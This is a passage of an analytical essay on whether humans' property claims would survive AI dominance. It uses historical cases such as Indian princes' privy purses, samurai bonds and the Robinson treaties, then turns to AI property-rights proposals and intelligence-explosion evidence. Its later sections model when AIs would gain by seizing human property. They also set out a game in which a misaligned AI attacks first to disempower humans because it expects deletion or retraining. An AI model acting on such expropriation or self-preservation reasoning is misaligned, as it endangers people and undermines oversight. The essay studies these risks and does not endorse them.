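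After troops arrived that August, Canada had much less reason to hurry. Officials began handing out the land, then cancelled the allotments and started again, and took more than ten years to finish. They assigned plots by lottery, which often scattered families. Speculators bought many claims cheaply while settlers from Ontario arrived in large numbers. Officials had underestimated the number of children, so 993 children received certificates worth $240 instead of the usual 240 acres, which by then cost well over $240. Many Métis left the province.

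The Manitoba Metis Federation sued the government in 1981. In 2013, 143 years after the promise, the Supreme Court of Canada declared that the Crown had failed to carry it out as the honour of the Crown required. The court awarded no land or money, though the ruling helped bring about later negotiations.

This is the commitment problem that Fearon and Powell describe. The Métis got their promise in the one winter when they had the upper hand, and its value depended on officials of a state that grew stronger every year. The Company asked for cash up front and land it could sell, had the British government's backing, and kept trading until its department stores failed in 2025. Humans who bargain with AIs while they still can would do better to copy the Company, although they might have no government to back them.

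### Who could overrule the company?

By the 1850s the East India Company had well over 200,000 soldiers, more than Britain's army had in peacetime. When Parliament moved to abolish its rule, the Company responded with a petition, drafted by its employee John Stuart Mill, and did not try to fight.

The Company's obedience is mildly encouraging, since it had more soldiers than its overseer. But its directors and shareholders lived in Britain and kept their money there. Its officers were mostly British and expected to retire at home, and it had just needed British troops to put down the revolt. The Company could therefore never really have used its soldiers against Parliament. AIs might have no homes, families or savings within human reach, so human overseers would need some other way to keep them obedient.

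The Company's Indian subjects had no such hold. They could use its courts, and some won, but they could not dismiss its directors or amend its charter. When the Company taxed through a famine or auctioned an estate after a flood, their only protection was a Parliament thousands of miles away that was not accountable to them.

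## What became of groups that lost power but kept legal claims?

For forty years, the East India Company's shareholders received a dividend guaranteed by Parliament, where they had many friends. India's princes, Japan's samurai, Germany's churches and the Anishinaabe of the Great Lakes had weaker positions, because their claims were on governments that had already taken their land or power and needed little more from them. Europe's landowners kept their estates while power moved to other classes. These groups are about the closest historical parallels to people living on property in an economy they no longer run.

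### The Indian princes

When Britain left India in August 1947, some 554 princely states covered 48 per cent of the country's area. Most of their rulers quickly gave Delhi control of defence, foreign affairs and communications, and over the next two years gave up the rest of their power. In return, each ruler kept his titles and private property and received a privy purse, a tax-free yearly payment to him and his successors.

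The government generally set each purse as a share of the state's old revenue, and the share fell as revenue rose. It was 7.5 per cent of revenue above 500,000 rupees, and the purse was usually capped at 1 million rupees, according to Geographic Insights (2021), a site hosted by Harvard. The Supreme Court of India's *Raghunathrao Ganpatrao v. Union of India* (1993) puts the total at about 58 million rupees a year. It also quotes V. P. Menon, an official who negotiated many of the agreements, as putting the states' cash balances at 770 million rupees. That would have paid for about thirteen years of purses.

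In October 1949 Vallabhbhai Patel, the minister in charge, told the assembly drafting the constitution that the princes' privy purses were a small price for a "bloodless revolution" and that failing to pay them would be "a breach of faith". He also said that nothing had compelled the rulers to join India. That was untrue of Hyderabad, which the Indian army had invaded a year earlier. Article 291 of the new constitution guaranteed the purses, but article 363 stopped the courts from hearing disputes about the agreements behind them, so the princes had no ordinary right to sue on those agreements.

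In the 1960s several former rulers joined an opposition party that beat some Congress candidates in the 1967 election. Indira Gandhi, the Congress prime minister, then took up abolition of the rulers' payments as a popular cause. Her first attempt to amend the constitution fell one vote short in the upper house in September 1970. According to the judgment published by Casemine, a legal database, the president withdrew recognition from all the rulers the next day, and the payments stopped at once. The Supreme Court struck down that order in December. Gandhi called an early election, won it easily, and amended the constitution by the end of 1971.

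The princes had received their purses for little more than two decades. In 1993 the Supreme Court upheld the amendment abolishing the purses, ruling that a government could revoke such a guarantee in the public interest and that judges could not turn a moral obligation into a legal one. Saving money can't have been the main reason for the amendment, because the purses made up well under 1 per cent of central government spending.

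Many princely families remained rich. A Supreme Court of India (2019) judgment concerns the nawab, or ruler, of Rampur, whose agreement gave him 700,000 rupees a year. His successor lost this payment in 1971, but nearly half a century later the family was still in court over how to divide its private estate.

### The samurai's bonds

The samurai, Japan's hereditary warrior class, made up 5 or 6 per cent of a population of about thirty million, according to Sakeda and Akita's *The Samurai Disestablished*. By the nineteenth century most drew a stipend, fixed in rice, from the lord of their domain. In 1868 a group of mostly lower-ranking samurai overthrew the shogun, Japan's military ruler. Three years later the new government abolished the domains and took over paying the stipends.

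It had already treated the losing side harshly. By January 1870 the shogun's own retainers had lost about 82 per cent of their stipends, as the economic historian Nakamura, in *National Unification and Land Reform in the Modernization Process of Japan (2)*, calculates. In December 1873 the government offered samurai with small stipends a voluntary exchange, worth six years' income, half in cash and half in bonds. Nearly 95,000 people eventually accepted. But the remaining stipends still took about a third of government revenue, and in August 1876 the government made the exchange compulsory. It gave 313,517 people bonds with a face value of 174.6 million yen, on terms that depended on their old income:

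| Old yearly stipend | People | Average bond (yen) | Interest rate | Average yearly interest (yen) | Interest as a share of old stipend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 yen or more | 519 | 60,527 | 5% | 3,026 | 34–44% |
| 100 to 1,000 yen | 15,377 | 1,628 | 6% | 98 | 46–74% |
| Under 100 yen | 262,317 | 415 | 7% | 29 | 88–98% |
| Stipends that holders could sell | 35,304 | 265 | 10% | 27 | about 100% |

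The last column shows that the poorest samurai kept nearly all of what income they still had, but earlier cuts had left them with very little. An income of 29 yen a year came to 8 sen a day, when a labourer earned 24 sen and even a poor family needed at least 100 yen a year. The government printed money to put down a rebellion in 1877, and the price of rice roughly doubled by 1880, so a bondholder's interest bought about half as much. The government kept paying, and it had redeemed the bonds by 1906. Nakamura finds that, after all the cuts since 1869 and the rise in prices, the former ruling class was receiving about 35 per cent of its old stipends by 1878. He considers the whole process close to cancellation without compensation.

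Samurai who could fight got better terms. About 92 per cent of the bonds paying 10 per cent interest went to Kagoshima, in the far south-west. Its samurai had helped win the revolution and were the most likely to start another. The official reason was that people there had been able to buy and sell their stipends. Kagoshima's samurai still rebelled a few months later, and a largely conscript army defeated them. After that, no group of samurai could threaten the government.

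The great lords took the largest percentage cut but remained rich. Iwakura Tomomi, a court noble and one of the government's leaders, helped them pool their bonds in a bank of their own, which paid dividends of 10 to 12 per cent a year. They lived on income from property rather than work, and the richest remained among Japan's top earners for decades. Their bank failed in the financial panic of 1927. After the Second World War, reforms under the American occupation abolished their titles and taxed the largest fortunes at up to 90 per cent.

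Some samurai no longer believed they were entitled to their stipends. In 1874 a former official named Abei Iwane wrote an angry letter to his governor, who was making it hard for him to give up his stipend. Abei argued that anyone who takes an unearned income for even one day deprives somebody else of a day's labour. Only 10 to 20 per cent of the samurai in his area were willing to give up their stipends, but a government could use Abei's argument against the rest.

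### The German churches

In 1803 the German princes who had lost land west of the Rhine to France compensated themselves with the territories and property of the Catholic Church. They also took on duties to support the clergy and the cathedrals. German states still pay the churches, partly because of that settlement and partly because of earlier seizures, such as those of the Reformation, and nineteenth-century agreements. This mixed origin helps explain why the Protestant churches, which had much less to lose in 1803, now get nearly 60 per cent of the money.

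The Humanistische Union, a civil-rights group that campaigns against the payments, added up the amounts in state budgets and put the 2026 total at a record €666 million (*Mehr Steuergeld für weniger Christen*, 2026). Every state except Bremen and Hamburg pays. The payments rise with civil servants' pay, so inflation hasn't eroded them as it did the samurai's interest. They make up only about 3 per cent of the churches' yearly income, which the group estimates at €22 billion or more.

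These claims have survived the end of the princes who first owed them, two world wars, Nazi rule and, on a reduced scale, communist rule in the east. The Weimar constitution of 1919 required the states to end the payments by buying the churches out under principles set by national law. The present constitution repeats this requirement, but no such law has ever passed. In some places, nobody seems to know exactly what the payments are for. When a member of Berlin's parliament asked about the land behind the city's first agreements, the city government replied in August 2026 that it had no information on the land's value or extent (Abgeordnetenhaus von Berlin, 2026).

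A buy-out is expensive for whoever happens to be in office. In April 2026 members of the far-right party Alternative for Germany (AfD) introduced a bill in the national parliament, Peterka, Höchst and colleagues (2026), in *Entwurf eines Gesetzes über die Grundsätze zur Ablösung der Staatsleistungen*, that would set the price at 18.6 times the yearly payment. At the 2025 rate of €657 million this comes to

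$$18.6\times 657\ \text{million}\approx 12.2\ \text{billion euros},$$

due within five years, with the federal government paying half. Others have discussed multiples as high as 40. Humanistische Union thinks the churches should get no final compensation at all after a century of payments. A state premier who expects to leave office within a decade spends less by carrying on, and the premiers blocked the last federal government's attempt at a buy-out. The current government apparently has no plans to try again.

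The AfD has also attacked the payments in the states. In June 2026 the governing parties and the Left voted down its motion to end them in Thuringia, taz's *Staatsgelder für Kirchen* (2026) reports. In neighbouring Saxony-Anhalt, its programme for the September election targeted payments of just over €40 million a year, according to *Wahl in Sachsen-Anhalt* (2026), a post on FUNDIWATCH, a site that monitors religious fundamentalism. So the churches' claim is safe for now, but mainly because other parties keep defending it or avoiding the question.

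### The Robinson treaties

In 1849 a party of Anishinaabe and Métis seized a copper mine on Lake Superior because the colonial government had let mining companies onto their land without a treaty. The next year William Robinson, acting for the Crown, signed two treaties with the Anishinaabe north of Lakes Huron and Superior. The Anishinaabe gave up a vast territory for £4,000 at once and £1,100 a year forever. The Crown also promised to raise the annuity if the land earned enough for it to do so without loss. The annuity would not exceed £1 (or $4) a person unless the Crown chose to pay more.

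The land turned out to be rich in timber and minerals. In 1875 the government raised the annuity to $4 a person, and it kept paying that amount for almost 150 years. For the roughly 40,000 people now covered by the Huron treaty, the total was about $160,000 a year, and by the end $4 would hardly have bought a cup of coffee. No government ever repudiated the treaties, so anyone who checked only whether the Crown still honoured the annuity would have counted this as a success.

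For much of that time the Anishinaabe had no good way to enforce the promise. From 1927 to 1951, Canadian law made it an offence to raise money for Indigenous land claims without official permission. Most First Nations people living under the Indian Act could not vote in federal elections until 1960. In 1982 Canada added existing treaty rights to its constitution, and the Superior and Huron nations later sued.

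In July 2024, in *Restoule*, the Supreme Court of Canada ruled unanimously that the Crown had dishonourably broken its promise. The court declined to set a sum and gave the Crown six months to negotiate a settlement with the Superior nations or name an honourable amount. The Huron nations had already agreed to a settlement of $10 billion for past losses, about $250,000 a person before legal costs, with Canada and Ontario each paying half. In January 2025 the two governments set the Superior nations' compensation at $3.6 billion, and those nations went back to court to argue that this was far too little.

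A claim that had lost almost all its value became worth billions, so such a loss need not be permanent. But six or seven generations had received $4 a year or less, and the claim regained its value only after its holders had gained the vote, lawyers and constitutional protection.

### Europe's landed aristocracy

In a 2024 essay on capital ownership, the AI researcher Beren Millidge treats the aristocrats of industrial Europe as a warning. Before industrialisation they held most of the capital and controlled most governments, so if owning capital were enough to keep a class on top, they should have ended up owning the factories too. Instead, within 100 or 200 years they had become a minor force at best, often without any violence. Millidge thinks this was mainly because new fortunes grew up in industries they didn't own. Critics replied that the heirs of the nobility are still very rich on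 average, and that an aristocrat can prosper while his class declines. Millidge accepts much of the second point, granting that many descendants live better than a lord did several centuries ago.

Studies of English wealth give the critics some support. The economic historians Gregory Clark and Neil Cummins followed 18,869 people with rare surnames through records of what they owned when they died between 1858 and 2012. Wealth in these families was still correlated five generations apart. They estimated that about 70 to 75 per cent of a family's advantage, measured in logarithms, passed from each generation to the next. If a family starts out $w_0$ times as rich as average and passes on a fraction $b$ each time, then after $n$ generations it is

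$$w_n=w_0^{\,b^n}$$

times as rich as average. With $b$ at 0.72, a family that began 100 times as rich as average would be about 2.4 times as rich after five generations. Its members would be comfortable, but nobody would call them a ruling class. The surnames also belonged to merchants and professionals as well as landowners, so the study is only indirect evidence about the aristocracy.

Sweden's nobles are easier to trace because historians can find them by name in estate records. Erik Bengtsson and colleagues found that in 1750 nobles were less than half a per cent of the population and held about 29 per cent of private wealth. By 1900 their lead in wealth had shrunk a lot. A few great landowners were still extremely rich, while some nobles had hardly anything. An average for all heirs hides that split, and people who argue from today's dukes consider only families that kept their titles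 and estates.

The timing in Britain complicates Millidge's explanation. According to the historian W. D. Rubinstein, landowners made up more than half of the country's richest people until about 1880, a century after the first factories. Their position worsened quickly after that, when cheap American grain pushed down rents, but they were also losing political power. In 1884 Parliament extended the vote to most working men in the countryside, and in 1911 the House of Lords lost its veto over most laws. The top rate of death duty rose from 8 per cent in 1894 to 40 per cent in 1919 and 80 per cent in 1949. It is hard to say how much of the decline came from new industries and how much from voters who no longer deferred to landlords.

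Some families stayed rich through all of this because of where their land was. The Grosvenors owned fields west of London that became Mayfair and Belgravia, and they are still among the richest people in Britain.

Landowners elsewhere often fared much worse, and the difference had more to do with politics than with industry:

- In Ireland, from 1903, the British government lent tenants the money to buy their farms and paid landlords a 12 per cent bonus for selling. The landlords had many friends in Parliament.
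- Estonia and Latvia broke up the estates of their German-speaking nobles after becoming independent at the end of the First World War. Latvia paid nothing for most of the land and Estonia paid around 3 per cent of its value.
- Japan's government bought out landlords after 1945 at fixed prices, largely in bonds, and inflation made the payment nearly worthless, as had partly happened to the samurai.
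- In the Soviet zone of Germany, officials confiscated estates of more than 100 hectares in 1945. Reunified Germany let this stand after 1990 and gave the families only modest compensation.

The last case is especially odd because the eastern German states still pay churches for property that princes took more than two centuries ago, yet families could not recover land that officials took within living memory.

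In *Autocracy and Redistribution* (2015), the political scientist Michael Albertus found that dictatorships have redistributed more land than democracies, mostly where the rulers had split from the landed elite and no court or legislature could stop them. The Baltic case fits this pattern poorly because Estonia and Latvia were democracies at the time, though their new voters and old landlords belonged to different peoples. AI dominance could meet both of Albertus's conditions, with rulers who owe nothing to human owners and no human institution able to stop them.

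### Who could make the payer pay?

Japan's new government also inherited the debts of the old domains, and it treated three groups of creditors differently. Foreign lenders got 3.45 million of their 4 million yen in cash. The government let farmers who had paid taxes in advance have their money back, because officials feared an armed rising. Domestic moneylenders had contracts that were no weaker, but they could neither send warships nor riot. They lost about 80 per cent of what the domains owed them, by Nakamura's estimate, and many of the big lenders in Osaka went bankrupt.

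Courts helped when a government was willing to obey them and couldn't easily change the law. India's Supreme Court ruled for the princes in 1970, and within about a year Indira Gandhi had the votes to amend the constitution. Canada's constitution is much harder to amend, and no major party there wanted to campaign against paying the Anishinaabe.

The princes and the German churches both had a constitutional guarantee, so votes seem to explain much of the difference in how their claims fared. There were a few hundred princely families in a country of over 500 million people. In 1990, 72 per cent of people in Germany belonged to one of the two big churches, and the largest party had "Christian" in its name. Membership has since fallen below 45 per cent, so the churches' claim may soon be tested with fewer voters behind it.

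Having members of one's own group in power protected claims much less reliably. Former samurai ran the government that ended the samurai's stipends. They ended them because the stipends cost too much, and because they wanted an army and a state that didn't depend on their old class. Iwakura made a special effort to help the great lords, but most samurai had no such patron. By the same reasoning, AIs that resembled humans, or had learned from them, would protect human claims only if they also wanted to.

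The type of claim also mattered. The princes lost a payment that only princes received, but kept houses and jewels that they held under the same law as every other Indian owner. A government can stop a special payment without alarming anyone else, while an attack on ordinary titles might worry millions of people. Ordinary title did not always protect owners, though. The German estates of 1945 were also ordinary private property, and the authorities set a limit of 100 hectares, above which the law no longer protected them.

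## Would taking human property put AIs' own property at risk?

If AIs owned shares, land and bank deposits, taking them from humans would violate the kind of property rights the AIs themselves relied on. In *The case for AI property rights*, Guive Assadi argues that this would give AIs enough reason to leave humans alone, even if humans were useless to them and easy to defeat.

### Assadi's argument

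The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Secure property is a focal point. Owners leave one another's things alone because each expects the others to do the same.
2. If a coalition violently takes everything that one group owns, the remaining owners will doubt that expectation. Each will fear being next, and many will work and invest less.
3. AIs that own property and trade with other owners would lose a lot from this doubt.
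4. They would lose more than they could gain by taking what humans own.
5. So they would leave human property alone, even if every human were a rentier, living on income from property and doing no productive work.

AIs wouldn't have to like humans or want anything from them for this to work. Assadi applies the argument to the stock example of a misaligned AI, one that wants only to make as many paperclips as possible. Such an AI could work, invest and spend its earnings on paperclips. It might prefer to own the whole world, but revolution is risky, and if it couldn't win alone, it would have to live among other owners afterwards.

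Assadi thinks large societies protect property because doing so solves a coordination problem that AIs would also have, not because humans have an instinct to respect property that AIs might lack. As evidence against such an instinct, he told Filan that among hunter-gatherers, a skilled hunter who refuses to share his kills typically faces ridicule, then ostracism and, if he still won't share, murder. But the same example shows that groups can live for a very long time under a rule that lets them take from their most successful members.

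Assadi's main illustration is Alaska, where he puts the value of all non-federal property at roughly $1 trillion. The other forty-nine states could amend the constitution to strip Alaskans of their rights, and would easily win a war against them. They don't do this partly because other Americans care about Alaskans, but Assadi thinks the bigger reason is that nobody would trust property rights afterwards and the economy would collapse.

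The gain would also be small, since a trillion dollars is about $3,000 for each American and well under 1 per cent of the country's household wealth. Filan pointed out that Alaskans own a lot of guns, and that his own position is much like an Alaskan's. Someone in Ohio who watched the army take over Anchorage could easily imagine Ohio being next. It is less obvious that an AI would see its own position as similar to a human's.

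Assadi uses another comparison to answer the worry that AIs will be too far ahead of humans to share a property system with them. A man selling ice cream on a beach might not understand Amazon's corporate structures even after ten years of lessons, yet Amazon doesn't take his ice cream. Assadi suggests that people keep whatever property rights they can understand, provided both sides started in the same system.

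But Amazon has no army, and if it robbed the ice-cream seller, it would face police and courts much stronger than itself. The Alaskan example avoids this problem, since the forty-nine states would control both the law and the army, but Alaskans are just as capable as other Americans. Neither of Assadi's examples has a stronger side that is both far more capable and in control of enforcement, as AIs would be under AI dominance.

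### When would a seizure pay?

Suppose that an AI owns 100 and would gain 5 by joining other AIs in taking everything humans own. Suppose also that the seizure raises the chance of someone later taking all of the AI's own property by $q$. The AI gains on average only if

$$100q<5,$$

so $q$ has to be less than five percentage points. What matters is the increase in risk. An AI that already faced a 20 per cent chance of losing everything would join if it expected that chance to stay below 25 per cent.

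Assadi also expects frightened owners to invest less. If this cut the value of the AI's holdings by 2, its net gain would be only 3, and it could accept an extra risk of up to three points.

The gain depends on how much humans own. If humans hold a fraction $h$ of all wealth, and every AI joins and takes loot in proportion to what it already has, each AI gains

$$\frac{h}{1-h}$$

for every 1 it owns. This is also the largest extra risk worth taking:

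| Human share of all wealth | Gain to an AI that owns 100 | Largest extra risk worth taking |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 25 | 25 points |
| 4.8% | 5 | 5 points |
| 1% | 1 | 1 point |
| 0.1% | 0.1 | 0.1 points |

In this model, humans therefore become safer as their share of the economy shrinks, because AIs have less to gain from robbing them. This is encouraging for people who expect to own a tiny part of an enormous economy, since even 0.1 per cent might be enough to live on very comfortably.

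However, the extra risk might shrink as well. AIs might hardly notice the seizure of a thousandth of all property. If $q$ were always half the human share, the seizure would pay whether humans owned 20 per cent of everything or 0.1 per cent. Assadi's argument works only if the precedent itself frightens other owners, however little the thieves take.

A small faction of AIs might also keep everything it took from humans. If AIs that owned 1 per cent of AI wealth took a human share of 0.1 per cent for themselves, a member with 100 would gain 10, instead of the 0.1 it would gain if all AIs shared the property. It could then accept an extra risk of ten percentage points of losing its own property. The Georgians who won Cherokee land in the lottery gained in a similar way. The remaining AIs would have reason to police the faction, as Assadi suggests, if they expected it to rob them later.

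Nobody has a good estimate of $q$. After the American government took Cherokee land, white Georgians seem to have trusted their own deeds as much as before, so for them $q$ was probably close to zero. Assadi's main evidence that $q$ would be large is the collapse of Russian output under War Communism. But the Bolsheviks took property from nearly everyone who produced anything, so that collapse is weak evidence about the effects of robbing people who produce nothing.

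### Could AIs draw the line at the unproductive?

Filan's main objection is that if humans did no useful work, AIs could take their property without losing the benefits of property rights, which let productive agents coordinate and give them a reason to invest. The AIs could adopt a rule that only those who don't contribute to the economy may lose their property. An AI that contributed would then have no reason to think its own property was at risk.

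Assadi imagines three kinds of AI, A, B and C, in order of increasing ability. The A AIs do useful work today, but newer AIs will probably make them obsolete, leaving them like the humans, with savings and nothing to sell. He says the rule "He who does not work, neither shall he eat" is bad for anyone who plans to retire. If the B and C AIs expect to become obsolete too, almost every AI has a reason to protect owners who no longer work.

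Suppose an A AI expects to be obsolete in ten years, and robbing humans now would raise its chance of losing everything after that from 10 to 30 per cent. It would lose 20 on average and gain only 5, so it should refuse. If it valued wealth after obsolescence half as much as wealth now, the expected loss would count as 10, and it should still refuse. If it valued that later wealth only a fifth as much, the loss would count as 4, and it should join the robbery.

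So the reply works only for AIs that expect to keep existing and wanting things after their work is done. Today, a developer that retires an AI model usually stops offering it to customers, and the model has no savings. An AI that expected its developer to switch it off would have no reason to protect its property, unless it cared what happened to that property afterwards, as people who write wills do. Assadi suggests that AIs might want to retire and enjoy their wealth, though his argument doesn't depend on this. Filan thinks companies would rather build AIs without that wish, and Assadi mostly agrees.

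AIs would also have to act on a fairly abstract worry. Assadi imagines them reasoning like the pastor Martin Niemöller in his famous lines about the Nazis, but starting with "first they came for the humans". Niemöller supported Hitler at first and, according to Assadi, turned against the regime only when it began to target Christians of Jewish ancestry, including members of his own congregation. AIs might also fail to act until the danger was close to them.

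As a more current test, Filan pointed out that humans kill pigs without worrying that this will set an example for AIs. Assadi answered that most people have never thought about future AIs, while AIs will certainly know that more capable ones are coming. But Filan noted that most people who work on AI risk, and think about future AIs all the time, still aren't vegetarians. Assadi said that perhaps he should become one again. The test is rough, because eating less meat would do very little to change how AIs behave, but it suggests that even people who understand this argument rarely act on it.

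### Upgrades and strikes

If engineers could keep upgrading old AIs, those AIs might never become obsolete, and they could support a rule that takes property from the unproductive without risking their own. Assadi replies that someone might then be able to upgrade humans too.

Filan expects AIs to be much easier to upgrade than humans. Engineers can record an AI's training data and settings, examine all of its neurons, and design it from the start with later improvements in mind, whereas nobody designed the human brain to be upgraded. Assadi answers that a digital emulation of a human brain would share many of these advantages. He also says that upgrades only need to be feasible for humans, even if upgrading AIs is cheaper. He finds it plausible that someone who began as a human could stay useful for a very long time, though he says his proposal does not depend on this.

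Much depends on what counts as an upgrade. If a company trains a new model and transfers the old model's property to it, the old model may be obsolete, but the property still belongs to a productive AI. A society of AIs could make this the normal arrangement, much as a firm keeps its buildings when it replaces its staff. Few AI owners would then be unproductive, so they would lose very little under Filan's rule. Humans could do something similar by putting their wealth in trusts that AIs manage, but nobody knows whether other AIs would count such a trust as productive.

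Progress might also stop eventually. Filan thinks engineers could some day reach the most efficient possible AI for a given amount of matter. Assadi replies that AIs might still become obsolete because tastes and ways of organising companies would keep changing. The AIs best at making one fad toy might not be best at making the next. Both treat this part of the discussion as very speculative.

A stronger reply applies even to AIs that are sure they will always be among the best. Filan described an economy in which the best AIs do 60 per cent of the work, weaker AIs do 40 per cent and humans do none. The best AIs do not fear losing their own property, but if they robbed the humans, the weaker AIs might go on strike or demand higher wages. If one of the best AIs paid weaker ones 20 a year and they demanded 10 per cent more after the seizure, the extra 2 a year would cancel out the 5 it gained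 in two and a half years.

Filan answers that the best AIs could get rid of the weaker ones and run copies of themselves on the same computers. Assadi thinks the weaker AIs might destroy their data centre first, since a computer is much easier to ruin than a field. He also expects small, cheap AIs to remain the best choice for simple, repetitive work, in which case the best AIs would soon have to build more of them. Filan replies that owners of very valuable computers would spend more on protecting them. The threat of a strike therefore depends on the best AIs still needing other AIs, much as Olson's ruler needs farmers.

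### Many AIs and no single winner

Assadi states the main conditions himself. There have to be many AIs at different levels of ability, and no single AI, or group of AIs acting as one, can be strong enough to do without everyone else. Humans and AIs also have to work together for a long time, so that AIs build up property under existing law and come to depend on it. In the interview, he and Filan add that AIs mustn't specifically hate humans.

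A single winner would have no other owners to fear, so in the model $q$ is zero and any gain makes the seizure worthwhile. Assadi accepts that an AI that could kill everyone by itself and build advanced nanotechnology in three days would have no practical reason not to steal everything.

Some cases fall in between, such as one AI that slowly pulls ahead of everyone, or twenty AIs that all improve very fast. Assadi thinks both would be more dangerous than gradual progress by many AIs but less dangerous than rapid progress by one. He has no firm view on which of the two intermediate cases is worse.

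He expects a long period of mixed work because AIs and humans have different strengths. At the start of 2026, the best AIs could answer more trivia questions than any person who has ever lived but had trouble booking a flight. If AIs stay this uneven, they won't overtake humans at everything at once, and for a while each will have something to sell the other.

Assadi proposes letting AIs own property and earn wages during that period. *AI Rights for Human Safety*, by Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein, makes a similar proposal, but Assadi says that, unlike his, it assumes AIs will want to buy human labour.

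### How likely is a sudden takeoff?

Assadi's argument could fail if there is a software intelligence explosion, in which AIs improve AI software faster and faster without needing more chips. He uses a model by the researchers Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth. Its key parameter, $r$, is the number of times software efficiency doubles each time the total research effort so far doubles.

Suppose that AIs do all the research, and that twice as efficient software does research twice as fast. Each doubling of efficiency then takes

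$$2^{\frac{1}{r}-1}$$

times as long as the one before. If $r$ is 2 and the first doubling takes six months, the next takes about four and the one after that takes three. Progress would run away within about two years, until it hit some physical limit. If $r$ is one half, the doublings take six months, then twelve, then twenty-four, and the explosion fizzles out.

Assadi describes the available estimates of $r$ as extremely noisy. They are below 1 for research on soybean yields and between 2.5 and 5 for semiconductors. He gives even odds that $r$ has been above 1 for AI in recent years. But developers were also adding chips and data then, whereas in a software explosion the stock of chips would be fixed and AIs would have to produce all their own data, so he puts the chance of an explosion at only 5 to 10 per cent.

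He gave Filan a similar figure for the overall danger. He thought the chance of something like human extinction or enslavement would be 5 to 10 per cent if governments gave AIs property rights, and perhaps twice as high if they did not. He said much of the remaining danger came from a single AI rapidly becoming far stronger than everyone else, which property rights could not prevent.

His estimate of the danger therefore depends heavily on how likely he thinks an explosion is. If an explosion has a 7.5 per cent chance and would end in disaster two times out of three, it adds 5 percentage points to the total risk. If its chance were 50 per cent, it would add 33.

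### The evidence from late 2026

The evidence since Assadi wrote in January 2026 has mostly gone against his low estimate. The evaluation organisation METR spent 11 weeks studying how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that the researchers found most informative, to avoid helping its competitors, but the researchers were able to publish their main conclusions.

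Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that the researchers tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI. They found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year. Their estimates of the speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how they analysed the benchmarks, and the figure fell to 1.4 times when they included other companies' models.

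Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that AI must have multiplied the work of Anthropic's researchers by much more than two. Progress comes from more chips as well as better software, so software research would have to go perhaps two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Research also needs computing power for experiments. If labour and computing power matter equally, software progress depends on the square root of labour, so tripling it takes nine times as much labour. Cotra roughly estimates that AI now helps Anthropic's researchers as much as ten extra-fast days in every day would. Staff informally reported a speed-up of about twelve times.

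This also gives some support to Assadi's point about chips. If AI has multiplied labour tenfold but only doubled the pace of progress, a shortage of computing power for experiments is already holding research back. With the square root in the formula and a fixed stock of chips, $r$ would have to exceed 2, rather than 1, for each doubling to come faster than the last.

A week after the assessment came out, Davidson, whose model Assadi used, moved strongly towards expecting AI to automate AI research soon, but only moderately towards expecting an explosion (*Updates from METR report*, 2026). He argues that a doubling of speed without more chips rules out the strongest claims that computing power limits progress, but that the limit could still appear later. He concludes that it could "go either way". Even without an explosion, he expects full automation to make AI progress two to three times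 as fast.

Other forecasters shifted their predictions further. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all predict that an AI able to replace a company's whole human research staff will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. Before the assessment, Daniel Kokotajlo had expected such an AI sooner than the rest of the group did, and he gave it a 50 per cent chance of arriving before 2029.

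METR's evidence on individual tasks is more mixed. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) measures tasks by how long they take human testers. In METR's original results, the length of task that the best AIs could complete doubled every four months, and its update found that some abilities were still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). But AIs did worse at work that needs judgement. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and AIs were worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments.

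The gap may be even wider in ordinary work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared a forecast built on METR's measurements with data from inside OpenAI and Google. The forecast for September 2026 was 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's own central estimate (about twelve minutes) and 177 times Google's (about nine minutes). Naam used hardly any data from Anthropic, which may be ahead of both. Still, METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that its tasks are much "cleaner" than most paid work.

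A 5 to 10 per cent chance of a software explosion now looks too low, and Davidson's view that it could go either way seems to fit the evidence better. The unevenness Assadi described has lasted, so AIs may still need people with good judgement for some time. But judgement about which research to pursue is one of the things companies most want to automate, and they might do it within a few years.

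Whether several developers keep pace with one another also matters for Assadi's argument. If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all automate research at about the same time, there may be several strong AIs with reason to fear one another, but they would have much less time to become ordinary property owners first. AIs haven't begun to own property, because no major legal system lets an AI hold a bank account or company shares in its own name. If AI research is fully automated in 2027 or 2028, lawmakers would have a year or two to change this before the most capable AIs stopped needing human colleagues.

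## Would giving AIs legal rights make human rights safer?

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Virginia Law Review, 2026), the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein propose letting AIs make contracts, hold property and sue anyone who harms them, as companies already can. They want lawmakers to grant these rights before AIs become dangerous. The purpose is to protect people, so the argument doesn't depend on whether AIs are conscious or deserve anything.

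### Why both sides would attack

Salib and Goldstein consider a misaligned AI that can plan and is roughly as capable as people, so it might win or lose a conflict with humans. Under current law, it belongs to the company that made it. If its goals overlap with the company's by 40 per cent, the company will want to replace it with an AI whose goals overlap by 80 per cent, and the courts and police will back the company. The company gets the benefit of shutting the AI down, while everyone shares the risk that it fights back.

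They turn this into a game with two moves. A human attack is anything that stops the AI from pursuing its goals, such as deleting or retraining it. An AI attack is anything that permanently disempowers humans. The AI's payoff comes first in each pair:

| | Humans attack | Humans leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| AI leaves humans alone | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

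If humans attack, the AI gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by holding back. If humans leave it alone, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by holding back. Attacking is better in both cases, and the same is true for humans. So both sides attack and get 1,000 each, when they could have had 3,000 each by holding back. Threats of punishment don't help, because an AI that already expects deletion has nothing more to lose.

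The numbers are arbitrary, but their order reflects an assumption that striking first brings a large advantage. Salib and Goldstein leave today's systems out of the model because an AI that was sure to lose would have no reason to attack.

### Why protection from deletion would not be enough

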